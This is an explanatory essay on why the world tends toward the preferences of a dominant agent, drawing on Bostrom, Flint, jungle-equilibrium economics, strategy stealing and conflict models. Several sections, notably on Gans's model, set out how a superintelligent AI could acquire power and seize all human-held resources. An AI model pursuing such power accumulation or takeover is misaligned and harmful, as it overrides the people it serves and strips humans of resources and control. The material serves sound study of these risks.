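# When one agent or aligned group holds far more power than everyone else: why the world tends toward its preferences, and what weakens that tendency

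## The claim and the conditions it depends on

If one agent, or a group whose members want the same things, holds far more power than everyone else, the world tends to move toward what that agent or group wants. Versions of this claim appear in political theory, in economics and, since the early 2000s, in writing about advanced artificial intelligence. The claim is conditional, so someone can accept it and still think that no such gap in power exists today or ever will. It also describes a tendency, so one powerful ruler who failed to get what he wanted does not refute it, though many such rulers would count heavily against it.

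The version best known in discussions of AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argued that the first superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) might well have no rival, and that it could then bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to block its top goal. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) extended the idea beyond machines by introducing the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, separates the question of whether a single AI project will gain such a lead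 from the question of whether it will use the lead to form a singleton.

The claim does not imply that the resulting world would be good or bad. Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". His 2003 paper imagines a superintelligence with philanthropic values and another whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips, and either would move the world toward what it wants.

### Power, preferences and the state of the world

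Max Weber classically defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on (quoted in *Power, Soft or Deep?*). It may rest on weapons, money, office or skill at persuasion. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert defines power without reference to resistance, as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. Weber's definition suits the claim here better, because a gap in power matters most when people want incompatible things.

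An agent's preferences are its ranking of possible states of the world from better to worse. A state of the world includes everything the ranking might concern, from who owns what to which laws are in force. Preferences need not be selfish. An agent may rank highest the states in which everyone is well fed, or in which other people decide for themselves.

An imaginary island helps distinguish these notions. It has 100 fields and three inhabitants, A, B and C, in descending order of strength. The island's state is who holds each field and what grows on it. Economists have built a formal model on a similar ranking, in which the stronger take from the weaker.

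A dominant agent has so much more power than everyone else that it might get its way even if they all opposed it together. The ranking alone does not make A dominant, because B and C together might still beat A even though A wins any quarrel with either one alone.

An aligned group is a set of agents whose preferences agree closely enough on the matters at stake that they act as one. Bostrom allows for this when he says that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and their holders would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A group's combined abilities amount to the power of a single agent only if its members act together. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program taken together could be far more capable than humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different parties might control different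 copies.

### What it means for the world to converge

The precise meaning of convergence here comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint wanted a definition of optimization that covered both a computer program and a building crew. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

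One of his examples is a team of people in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. Left alone, they will build the house. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a wall, they will rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls lack this property, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they come to rest. A satellite nudged off its path stays in the new orbit. A bottle cap, which the AI researcher Daniel Filan had raised as an awkward case for earlier definitions, keeps water inside a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out.

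Suppose each field on the island can grow either barley or wheat, and A wants barley on the 60 fields nearest the spring but does not care about the other 40. Counting only crops, the island has 2^100 possible states (about 10^30), and A's target set contains 2^40 of them (about a trillion). A random planting would land in that set about once in a billion billion tries. The island converges if it still ends up there year after year, and returns there after a flood or after C sows wheat by the spring one night.

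The definition of convergence needs a set of possible states, a smaller target set that the dominant agent prefers, a basin of starting states and a time limit. The world converges if, from any state in the basin, it tends to enter the target set within the time limit and to return there after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. Flint suggests the time limit as a refinement, since every physical system runs down eventually.

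A system recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside its basin. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley only if it starts inside the valley, and the builders cannot recover from a disturbance that kills them. Flint also observes that when one part of a system steers the rest, the system may withstand large changes to what is being steered but fail after a tiny change to the part that steers. A robot can cope with a vase that someone has moved, but a cut wire may stop the robot for good. Similarly, the island recovers from floods and stray wheat because A deals with them, and it may not recover from A's death.

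Some preferences have no natural end point. Flint's example is a person trying to make money, who could always have a higher bank balance. For an agent like that, convergence means the world keeps moving to states the agent ranks higher, without reaching a final one.

The definition would be empty if one could infer an agent's preferences from the outcome alone. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion of the same problem, notes that whatever a system does, one could say it was optimizing for the exact outcome that followed. It does not treat this as a serious challenge, but says a good definition has to deal with it. Because every outcome would otherwise confirm the present claim, one must first establish the agent's preferences from independent evidence, such as what it says or has chosen before, and only then look at where the world went.

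### The test for influence

A world can converge on what someone prefers without that person having any effect on it. A might want barley, and the 60 fields might carry it every year only because wheat rots in the wet ground there. An agent's influence is how much the outcome would change if that agent's preferences changed and everything else stayed fixed, including the other agents' preferences and everyone's strength. If A came to want wheat by the spring and the 60 fields switched to wheat as a result, A would have a great deal of influence.

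Flint calls a related idea retargetability. A ball rolling into a valley goes to the bottom, and no small change to the ball or the valley will send it anywhere else in particular. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, the ball ends up in the same place, but flipping a sign in the robot's code would make it work to put the ball at the highest point. Similarly, a small change in what a dominant agent wants can greatly change where the world ends up.

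Getting what you want is weak evidence of influence. Suppose C also likes barley by the spring. C gets his wish every year, but barley would have grown there even if he had preferred wheat. The political philosopher Brian Barry called this luck. As *power and luck* (2012) explains his terms, a person's luck is his chance of getting what he wants without trying, and his decisiveness is how much trying would raise that chance. C has luck of 1 and decisiveness of 0.

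Barry's measure of power covers hypothetical situations as well as the actual one. An actor has more power if he would still be decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. If B and C both like barley, A gets barley without trying, and A's decisiveness this year is also 0. But if the others had wanted wheat, A would still have got barley. C, facing the same opposition, would not have. A dominant agent is at the top of Barry's scale because it would be decisive even if everyone else wanted the opposite.

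Abizadeh gives the example of a man in a patriarchal society, who can often get what he wants in a way a woman cannot, sometimes without intentionally doing anything. Whether this counts as power is disputed. He has influence, as defined here, if the social order would still have served him had he wanted something else, but if it would have produced the same outcome regardless, he merely happened to want that outcome.

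Two details of the test are easy to get wrong. First, an agent can have influence without acting. B may plant barley every spring because B knows A likes it and wants to avoid a fight. If B knew that A preferred a different crop, B would plant that instead. Second, testing an aligned group means changing the preferences of all its members at once. If only one member of a ruling council of five had different preferences, the other four might carry the policy through unaltered, so testing the members one at a time would make each of them look powerless.

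### Dominant agent, decisive strategic advantage, singleton, unipolar world

Some of these terms can apply when others don't, though writers often use them interchangeably, and in some imagined futures all of them would apply.

An agent is dominant only within a particular area. If A could beat B and C together, A dominates the island, but a passing warship could end that. A therefore has no decisive strategic advantage and has not founded a singleton, and A's dominance there doesn't show whether the wider world is unipolar. Bostrom similarly says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

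The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may not use it. The usual historical candidate is the United States in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. It proposed international control of atomic energy, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the Soviet bloc could easily be outvoted. The Cold War followed, and no singleton formed. It is doubtful, though, that the American lead was large enough to qualify. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader thought an early atomic attack could have given the United States control of the world, and another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. A clearer example would be a hypothetical state that could certainly conquer everyone else but chose not to. How large a lead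 is needed also depends on circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

A singleton can exist without a dictator. Bostrom says it must be able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic could do both even if its citizens disagreed about nearly everything and no person or like-minded faction was dominant. Such a republic could arise by treaty, without any state ever having held a decisive lead. Bostrom also describes a singleton with no government, based on a moral code whose followers favour one another. Everyone else therefore benefits from joining, until the code governs the whole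 world.

Unipolar describes how power is spread among the parties. Political scientists commonly apply the word to the years after the Soviet collapse of 1991, when the United States had no equal. But Russia kept its nuclear arsenal, so the United States had no decisive strategic advantage, and other states still made their own decisions at the highest level, so there was no singleton. It is also unclear whether the United States was dominant in the strict sense of being able to prevail against all other states combined. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and by that definition the 1990s were multipolar. Here, multipolar means that several powers have comparable strength.

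### The argument in six conditions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) shows how a related argument can be set out in steps, though it starts from competence, whereas the present claim starts from strength. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them, and the systems can manoeuvre their way into making others. Humans then lose control of the future, and the future is bad by human values. That last step is a value judgement, and the argument below has no such step. The main counterargument on the same page is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them.

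It has six conditions:

1. **Override.** The dominant agent can prevail even if everyone else opposes it together.
2. **Reach.** What it wants touches things that others need or use. If A cares about a single field by the cliff, life on the other 99 can go on much as before.
3. **Use.** It chooses to use its power, openly or by letting others anticipate it, when its wishes and theirs conflict.
4. **Unity.** If the dominant party is a group, its members go on agreeing about the matters at stake and acting together. A single agent meets this condition trivially.
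5. **Execution.** Its orders produce the results it intended. Whoever does the planting has to know barley from wheat, and has to plant what A asked for.
6. **Persistence.** Its power and its preferences both last long enough for the world to reach the states it prefers and to return to them after a disturbance.

Convergence weakens if any one of these conditions fails, but the effect depends on which one. Without override or execution, the island may never reach A's target set. Without persistence, it may reach the set and later leave it. If reach fails, the claim is still true but much less informative. For example, if A cares about only one field, half of all possible plantings already satisfy A, so you learn almost nothing about the island from knowing A's wishes.

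The argument needs all six conditions to hold at once, so it is more fragile than any one of them suggests. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only 53 percent of the time. In practice, they would tend to hold or fail together, because an agent strong enough to override everyone is more likely to stay in power, and a group that splits may lose the ability to override anyone.

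## Power as rank: a model in which the stronger take from the weaker

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, formally model an economy in which only strength decides who holds what. They start from the standard textbook model of a market, in which people own goods at the outset and then trade them. Their jungle replaces initial ownership with a ranking of people by strength.

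Most of the six conditions hold in the jungle model by assumption. The stronger of any two agents always prevails, always takes what it wants, and never loses its rank. The model leaves open only reach, meaning how much the strong want the things the weak need, and much of the outcome depends on that alone.

### Choosing in order of strength

The jungle contains N agents and K kinds of goods, with a fixed total of each good. Every agent has preferences over bundles of goods and a consumption set, which limits how much that agent can use. Agents are ranked by strength, with no ties, and everyone knows the ranking. If agent i ranks above agent j, then i can take anything j has and loses nothing by taking it. Strength can take non-physical forms, and Piccione and Rubinstein mention charm, powers of persuasion, and the seniority that gets someone the best space in an office car park.

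A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent can get a bundle it prefers by taking goods that nobody holds or goods held by one weaker agent. Formally, let z^i be the bundle agent i holds and z^0 the goods nobody holds. The division is an equilibrium if no agent i can assemble a bundle that it can use and strictly prefers to z^i by adding goods from either z^0 or the holdings z^j of one weaker agent j.

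One such division results when the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle from everything there is, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Nobody then wants to take anything, because whatever a weaker agent has was still available when the stronger one chose. An equilibrium therefore always exists. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that this equilibrium is the only one if the jungle is "smooth", which roughly means that agents always prefer more of every good, prefer mixtures to extremes, and have preferences and limits without kinks.

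If each agent had a single favourite at its turn, the resulting division is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The strongest agent took its favourite bundle out of everything, so any change to that bundle would make it worse off. If that bundle stays fixed, the second-strongest agent already has its favourite out of what remains, so changing its bundle would make it worse off too. The same reasoning applies to each weaker agent in turn.

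Efficiency in this sense does not measure fairness, since a division that gives everything to one agent can be efficient. If coercion can produce efficient outcomes as trade can, efficiency is a weak reason to favor either. Rubinstein, in his own closing remarks, describes the paper as a rhetorical exercise. He asks audiences to imagine the first economics lecture at the University of the Jungle, where students learn much the same theorems that other students learn about markets.

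### Dividing the island's 100 fields

Suppose the island's 100 fields are equally good and each inhabitant can use at most 40. A chooses first and takes 40. B takes 40 of the remaining 60, and C gets the last 20.

The final division does not depend on who held the fields at the start. If C starts with all 100, A and B take 40 each from C. If a flood later ruins A's boundary markers and leaves A with 10 fields, A takes 30 more, B replaces any fields it loses by taking from C, and the island returns to the same division. This resembles Flint's idea of a system that returns to its target after a disturbance. However, Piccione and Rubinstein prove only where the taking stops. Their model does not include time, so it does not show how long the island takes to get there.

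Now let the number of fields A can use vary, while B and C can still use 40 each.

| Fields A can use | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of strength affects the division, not the size of A's lead, because the stronger side never loses. If A, B and C had 100, 99 and 98 units of strength, the division would be the same as if they had 100, 2 and 1. The jungle therefore supports a claim about agents with *slightly* more power just as well as one about agents with far more, which is a reason to be cautious about how much it proves.

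The same result can occur without violence. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, gold takes the place of strength. A chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while each merchant has some gold and wants only a house. The richest merchant gets his favourite house, the second richest gets his favourite among the rest, and so on, however small the differences in wealth.

How much the weak keep depends on satiation, the point beyond which more resources don't further an agent's goals. When A can use only 20 fields, C still has as many as C can use, despite being the weakest person on the island. As A becomes able to use more, C loses fields first. B loses nothing until A can use more than 60, so B has little selfish reason to object before then.

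Differences in taste can protect the weak in a similar way. If every agent wants exactly one house, and the strongest prefers a house that everyone else ranks last, the others lose nothing when the strongest chooses first. Piccione and Rubinstein show that in such a case, market prices could even make the strongest agent the poorest.

### How much protection satiation gives

Without limits on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything, and Piccione and Rubinstein admit that their model would then be uninteresting. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. But they agree that the desire for wealth has no such limit, because people also want wealth for status or for influence over collective decisions. They leave those motives out, as standard market models do. A ruler who can eat only so much grain may still want every granary, so the protection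 in the table applies only when the strong agent's goals, and not just its appetite, can be satisfied with less than everything.

Even a satiated agent may keep what it doesn't need. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, studied agents who need goods in fixed proportions, as people need left and right shoes. If there are two left shoes and one right shoe, a strong agent who needs one pair can take all three. The spare left shoe adds nothing for the strong agent, but in their example the weaker agent could have used it. This is an equilibrium because the strong agent has no reason to give the spare away and the weaker agent can't seize it. Only a gift from the strong agent would make the division efficient.

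On the island, this would mean that A uses 40 fields and fences off the other 60. Piccione and Rubinstein rule that out by assuming that agents cannot hold more than they can use. Without that assumption, a satiated agent is indifferent to the surplus, and the weak depend on what it happens to do. In another of Houba and colleagues' examples, the strong agent cares only about the total quantity of its goods, while the weak agent would prefer a balanced mix. A one-for-one swap would help the weak agent without making the strong one worse off, but the strong agent has no reason to agree to it.

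A flaw in the original definition of equilibrium also shows up with shoes. The definition lets an agent consider robbing only one person at a time. If a strong agent has no shoes, one weaker agent has a left shoe and another has a right shoe, the strong agent takes neither, because a single shoe is useless to it. This counts as an equilibrium even though the strongest agent could easily do better by taking both. Houba and colleagues therefore let an agent take from several weaker agents at once. They prove that, under rather weak assumptions, the equilibria are then exactly the divisions that result when agents choose in order of strength. A later book chapter by Richter and Rubinstein (2024), also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, likewise lets an agent take from one or more weaker agents.

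### A superintelligent AI in the jungle

Gans (2018) used the jungle model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* to work out when Bostrom's paperclip story would come true. His model has a single resource, with total supply X, and a population of humans labelled by strength from s = 0 (the weakest) to s = 1 (the strongest). A person of strength s holds f(s) units of the resource. An AI starts with none and gets utility π_A(x; θ) from x units, where θ represents its production technology.

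In Gans's Proposition 1, the only equilibrium is for the AI to take everything if two conditions hold. First, the AI must be stronger than every human, which means its strength must be greater than 1. Second, it must still benefit from a little more of the resource when it already has all of it (∂π_A(X; θ)/∂x > 0). The proposition generalizes the last row of the island table, and Gans omits the proof as trivial.

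The AI loses nothing by taking, so it takes whenever the benefit is greater than zero. It would seize the last field to make one more paperclip, even if it gained almost nothing from that paperclip. But if its ideal quantity is less than X, it leaves something for humans.

With today's technology, most of the world's resources would be useless to an AI that makes paperclips, because paperclips need certain metals and machines. But the AI can spend resources on research that lets it use more of them. Gans writes r(θ) for the total resources it can extract after investing θ in research, which leaves r(θ) − θ for making paperclips. The AI keeps investing until one more unit of research yields only one more unit of resources, r′(θ) = 1, or until it is using everything, r(θ) = X. Humans are left with nothing only if the AI reaches X, because otherwise some resources remain useless to it.

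Even an AI with a limited target may keep taking resources. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument about an AI told to make a million paperclips. An AI that reasons in probabilities can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may make spare paperclips or, if the target is exactly a million, build ever more computing hardware to recount them. This argument depends on the AI having no other concerns. Each recount would normally remove less doubt than the one before, so an AI that placed even a modest value on leaving resources alone would stop at some point. In the jungle, taking is free and the AI values only its target, so it has no reason to stop.

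Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already the strongest. In Proposition 2, it starts with a strength of 0 and has to buy power. Let c(y) be the resources it must spend to reach strength y. Each further increase in strength costs at least as much as the last. At strength y, the AI can take everything held by people weaker than y, so it chooses y to maximise

π_A( ∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y) ).

A small step up the ranking gains the AI what the next person holds, f(y), and costs it c′(y). Gans shows that the AI climbs to the top and takes everything if f(s) > c′(s) for every s, meaning that each person owns more than it costs to overtake them. He also gives an alternative condition, that f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for all s and f(1) > c′(1). The first inequality means that the profit from each step never rises as the AI climbs, so if the last step is profitable, as the second requires, every earlier step is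 too.

Suppose, for example, that 100 fields are spread evenly over the population, so that f(s) = 100 throughout, and that reaching rank y uses the equivalent of c(y) = 40y² fields. Even near the top, climbing uses fields at a rate of about 80 and gains them at a rate of 100, so the AI goes all the way. It uses the equivalent of 40 fields on power, keeps 60 for paperclips and leaves humans with none. If power takes twice as many fields, so that c(y) = 80y², climbing beyond y = 0.625 uses more fields than it gains, so the AI stops there. It takes 62.5 fields, uses 31.25 of them on power and leaves the strongest 37.5 percent of people alone. Climbing to the top would leave it with only 20 fields for paperclips instead of 31.25.

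The AI must also draw the resources for each step from what it has already taken. Gans writes this condition as ∫₀^y f(s) ds > c(y + dy). It implies that c(0) = 0, so taking from the weakest person must require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI gets started through persuasion or trade. If the first step requires nothing and every step yields more than it uses, the proceeds always cover the next step. The AI can't start at all if the first step requires resources it doesn't have. In Proposition 3, Gans argues that an AI would refuse to build a separate power-seeking AI and delegate the climb to it.

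### Fights, alliances and the work of the weak

Piccione and Rubinstein defend the assumption that taking uses no resources by noting that textbook market models also leave out the costs of trading and enforcing property rights. Rubinstein adds that if both sides know who would win, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand over goods without a fight. Societies often have rituals that help people recognise relative power and so avoid fights. The assumption is therefore reasonable when it is obvious who is stronger. When it isn't, people fight, which uses up resources, and how much stronger one side is begins to matter. Gans relaxes the assumption only partly, because his AI must use resources to acquire power but not to exercise it.

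The jungle model doesn't allow alliances. This matters little if A is dominant, but a great deal if A is only first in the ranking. Proposition 1 has the same weakness. It requires the AI to be stronger than each human individually, so humans acting together might still stop it. Piccione and Rubinstein hoped to add alliances later and reported that the stability of alliances looked like "a subtle issue".

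The model also excludes secure property and bargaining. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) let the stronger of two agents impose only the divisions of goods that property rights allow. Coercion then works as a threat before the two agents bargain. Houba and Luttens conclude that voluntary exchange rarely begins from the pure jungle division.

The example so far has ignored who works the fields. If A can farm only 40 fields but wants the grain from all 100, A's best plan is to make B and C farm the other 60 and hand over the harvest, except for what they need to go on working. The limit on how much A can farm would no longer protect B and C's grain, but A would have a reason to keep them alive. The AI in Gans's model doesn't need people's labour, because people matter to it only as holders of resources.

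Production can also make coercion wasteful. Piccione observes that a strong agent may have several equally good ways to produce what it wants and no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. For example, a stronger agent A might water its crops from the only well a weaker agent B can use, even though a stream would have served A just as well.

Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli study this kind of economy in *The Market and the Jungle* (2026, preliminary version). In their model, people choose occupations, which determine what they can produce and how much they value different goods. Then they either trade in a market or enter a jungle, where a random draw ranks them by strength. In the jungle, stronger people can dictate what weaker people supply and consume, within the limits of what each person is able to do.

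Carbajal and colleagues find that choosing in order of strength still gives a Pareto efficient result, but only if everyone's money holdings stay fixed. Suppose A holds a field that is worth 1 coin a year to A and 5 to C. With money holdings fixed, moving the field to C would make A worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement. In a market, C could rent the field from A for 3 coins a year, and both would gain. The jungle has no institution to enforce such a payment, so A keeps the field and the island loses 4 coins of value a year. The jungle therefore need not maximise surplus, the total value people get from the goods, measured in money.

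For any given set of occupations, they prove that the market's total surplus is at least as high as the jungle's. The totals are equal when there is enough to satiate everyone at once, as on an island with 120 fields. The jungle's total is lower if, for example, someone is strong enough to take everything they want, but maximising the total would require them to take less.

When people choose their occupations with the coming system in mind, the market is still guaranteed to do at least as well in total as the jungle if every occupation open to people in the jungle is also open to them in the market, and if nobody can affect prices by changing occupation. Otherwise, the jungle may do better. Carbajal and colleagues suggest that social exclusion and monopoly could help explain why coercive economies survive alongside markets.

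In one worked example, two identical people can each supply or receive two goods. In the best market outcome, they specialise in different goods and trade, and each gets a payoff of 3.5. Without specialising or trading, each would get 3. In the jungle equilibrium where both choose the same occupation, the stronger person forces the weaker to supply one unit of each good, so the stronger gets 4 and the weaker gets 0. Before the draw that decides who is stronger, each person's expected payoff is 2, so both would prefer the market.

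After the draw, the winner has 4, more than it would have under any market outcome in the example. A dominant agent is already in the winner's position, so the loss of total surplus gives it no reason to stop taking unless others can pay it to stop and it can rely on being paid.

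## Power as a contest: when a lead becomes control

In the jungle model, 99 units of strength lose to 100 as surely as 2 units do. Most wars, elections and business rivalries are less predictable, and a side that is slightly ahead may win only slightly more often. How much a lead matters therefore depends on how power affects the outcome. Influence may be proportional to power, so that an agent with 90 percent of the resources gets about 90 percent of the influence. It may instead change little as a lead grows, then jump when one side passes a threshold.

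### Proportional influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the proportional answer its best-known form. He imagined people competing for influence with an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. That influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

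The name comes from a proof in game theory. In a two-player game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

If A can copy a rival's strategy, A's share of influence should on average match its share of resources. Suppose A holds 90 fields and the rival holds 10. A divides its fields into nine estates of 10 and has each do whatever the rival does. All ten estates now follow the same strategy, so on average each should end up with a tenth of the influence, and A with nine tenths. Christiano called the idea that a strategy can be copied an assumption because an argument of this kind, by the researcher Jessica Taylor, depends on it.

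The reasoning sets only a minimum for how well the larger party can do. A might do better by using all 90 fields together, which the rival couldn't copy with 10.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* applies the idea to humanity as a whole. Humanity starts with all the power, so it can lose power only by giving some up irreversibly. If it does so without wanting to, it must have made a mistake.

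Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail, and several are mistakes of this sort. People can't match an AI's strategy if they don't know how to build an AI that works for them. They may also care less about the distant future than the AI does. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value, if on reflection they would have wanted to give the long term more weight. Christiano then added to his list the case in which people hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

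Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its owners' wishes might repeat their errors, and a rival AI might exploit those errors. Christiano answered that the owners could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence on their behalf, and leave the details to it. This works only if the owners can trust the AI with the details, so it relies heavily on solving alignment first.

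The floor also disappears if a small party can do damage that a large party can't undo. A rival with 10 fields might poison the island's spring, and A couldn't restore the water by poisoning it too. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that well-behaved AIs could fail to stop hostile ones partly because of such imbalances between attack and defence. Taylor avoids this problem by assuming that the total to be won is fixed.

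### Voting weights and thresholds

Voting works differently. Suppose proposals need 51 of 100 votes to pass, and three voters have 51, 25 and 24. The first voter can pass or block any proposal alone. The other two have only 49 votes between them, so nothing they do affects the result.

If the first voter loses two votes, making the weights 49, 26 and 25, it is no longer a dictator. Any two voters can now pass a proposal and none can pass one alone, so the three have equal power, even though the first has nearly twice as many votes as either of the others.

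The Banzhaf measure of voting power quantifies this as how often one voter's switch would change the result if all the other votes were equally likely to go either way. With weights of 51, 25 and 24, the first voter's switch always changes the result, and the others' never do. With 49, 26 and 25, each voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The measure resembles the earlier test for influence.

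A voter who holds the quota meets the override condition exactly, but one just below the quota may be far from meeting it. However, the calculation treats every combination of voters as equally likely. If the voters with 26 and 25 votes would never cooperate with each other, the voter with 49 will usually get its way by winning over one of them. The calculation also holds only if the losers obey the result.

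### A formula that covers both answers

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns the effort each side puts into a conflict into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. A common version is

p = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' efforts, p is the first side's chance or share, and m is the decisiveness of the conflict. A higher m means that the contest rewards an advantage in effort more strongly.

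A side that puts in three times its rival's effort wins about 63 percent of the time at m = 0.5, 75 percent at m = 1, and 99 percent at m = 4.

| Decisiveness (m) | Effort 51 to 49 | Effort 3 to 1 | Effort 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 63% | 75% |
| 1 | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 52% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 54% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The proportional answer is the row for m = 1. The threshold answer is the limit as m grows without bound, and the jungle model, in which taking uses up no resources, is this limiting case. But a lead of 51 to 49 needs an m of about 100 to win 98 percent of the time.

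At m = 0.5, A has only a 75 percent chance of winning with 90 percent of the effort, which seems to break the floor that strategy stealing provides. But if A could enter the contest as nine independent forces of 10, against a rival force of 10, each would have a one-tenth chance of winning, and A's total chance would be 90 percent. Nine firms can compete for customers this way, but nine armies that have to pass through the same narrow valley can't, because most of the soldiers would be waiting behind the others.

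It also matters whether p is the stronger side's share of the prize or its chance of winning all of it. Two firms may split a market 75 to 25, but two claimants can't split a throne, so the stronger one has a 75% chance of getting everything and a 25% chance of getting nothing. The stronger side has the same influence on average in both cases, but in the second the outcome reflects only one side's wishes, and that may be the weaker side.

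Nobody seems to know how decisive real conflicts are. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) looked for clear empirical evidence on the shape of the function and found none. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost a battle. The formula gives a side with double the effort an 80 percent chance of winning at m = 2 and 94 percent at m = 4, so if Clausewitz was right, m was high in the battles of his time. A war can be much less decisive than a battle, since the loser of a battle may retreat, recruit and try again.

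### Why the poorer side often fights harder

So far we have treated each side's effort as fixed. In practice, people choose how much effort to put into fighting, and that effort can't go into growing food. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that, because of this choice, the poorer side often ends up closer to its rival than it began. He called this the paradox of power.

In a simple version of his model, A has 75 workers and B has 25. Each side sends some workers to fight and the rest to farm. Each farm worker grows one unit of grain, and the contest formula divides the whole harvest, I, into shares p₁ for A and p₂ for B.

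If A moves one more worker from farming to fighting, the harvest shrinks by one unit, of which A would have received p₁. In return, A's share rises by m·p₁·p₂/F₁, which is worth m·p₁·p₂·I/F₁ in grain. A keeps moving workers until the gain equals the loss, which happens when F₁ = m·p₂·I. By the same reasoning, B stops when F₂ = m·p₁·I.

Both equations can hold only if the two efforts are equal. If A fought harder than B, A would have the larger share, but the equations would then require B to fight harder than A. At m = 1, each side sends 25 workers to fight, which is all of B's workers. A's other 50 workers grow all the grain, and each side gets 25 units. B ends with the same income as A despite starting with a third as many workers.

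A could send more fighters, but it would lose as much by taking another worker out of the fields as it would gain from the extra fighter. A does better keeping its other workers farming, even though half of what they grow goes to B.

This stops working for B when B runs out of workers. At m = 4, equal effort would take 40 fighters from each side, but B has only 25 workers. A then does best with about 35 fighters, which wins it 79 percent of the harvest. A's income is about 3.7 times B's, although A started with only 3 times as many workers. With these numbers, A's lead in income exceeds its lead in workers once m passes about 3.4.

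When decisiveness is low, the effect persists even with a huge gap in resources. Suppose A has 99 workers and B has one. At m = 1, A sends 9 to fight and B sends its only worker. B gets 9 of the 90 units harvested, nine times what its worker could have grown in peace. At m = 4, B gets about 0.8 units, less than the worker could have grown. So an agent with far more power than everyone else may get almost the whole harvest or only nine tenths of it, depending on m.

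Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants chose between producing income and fighting over it. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others got a random new partner each round.

Durham and colleagues compared two predictions. In a Nash equilibrium, each player makes the best reply to what the other is doing, as A and B do above. In the cooperative outcome, players make choices that give the group a larger total income. The results overwhelmingly supported the Nash prediction, though people cooperated somewhat more than it predicts. People who kept the same partner cooperated more. Cooperation was also greater in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole, which suggests that some people were learning to cooperate.

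The experiments also supported the paradox. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) conclude in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. They use the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor. The experiments show that people respond to the model's incentives roughly as it predicts, but not which value of m applies to a real war, because the experimenters set the rules of the contest.

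### How one ruler absorbs the rest

In the paradox of power, B gets its workers back every year. If the winner instead takes the land that supports the loser's army, a lead today also affects the next fight.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied rivals who fight over the resources that they also use for fighting. He found that they can coexist without a ruler only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and every rival has enough income to survive.

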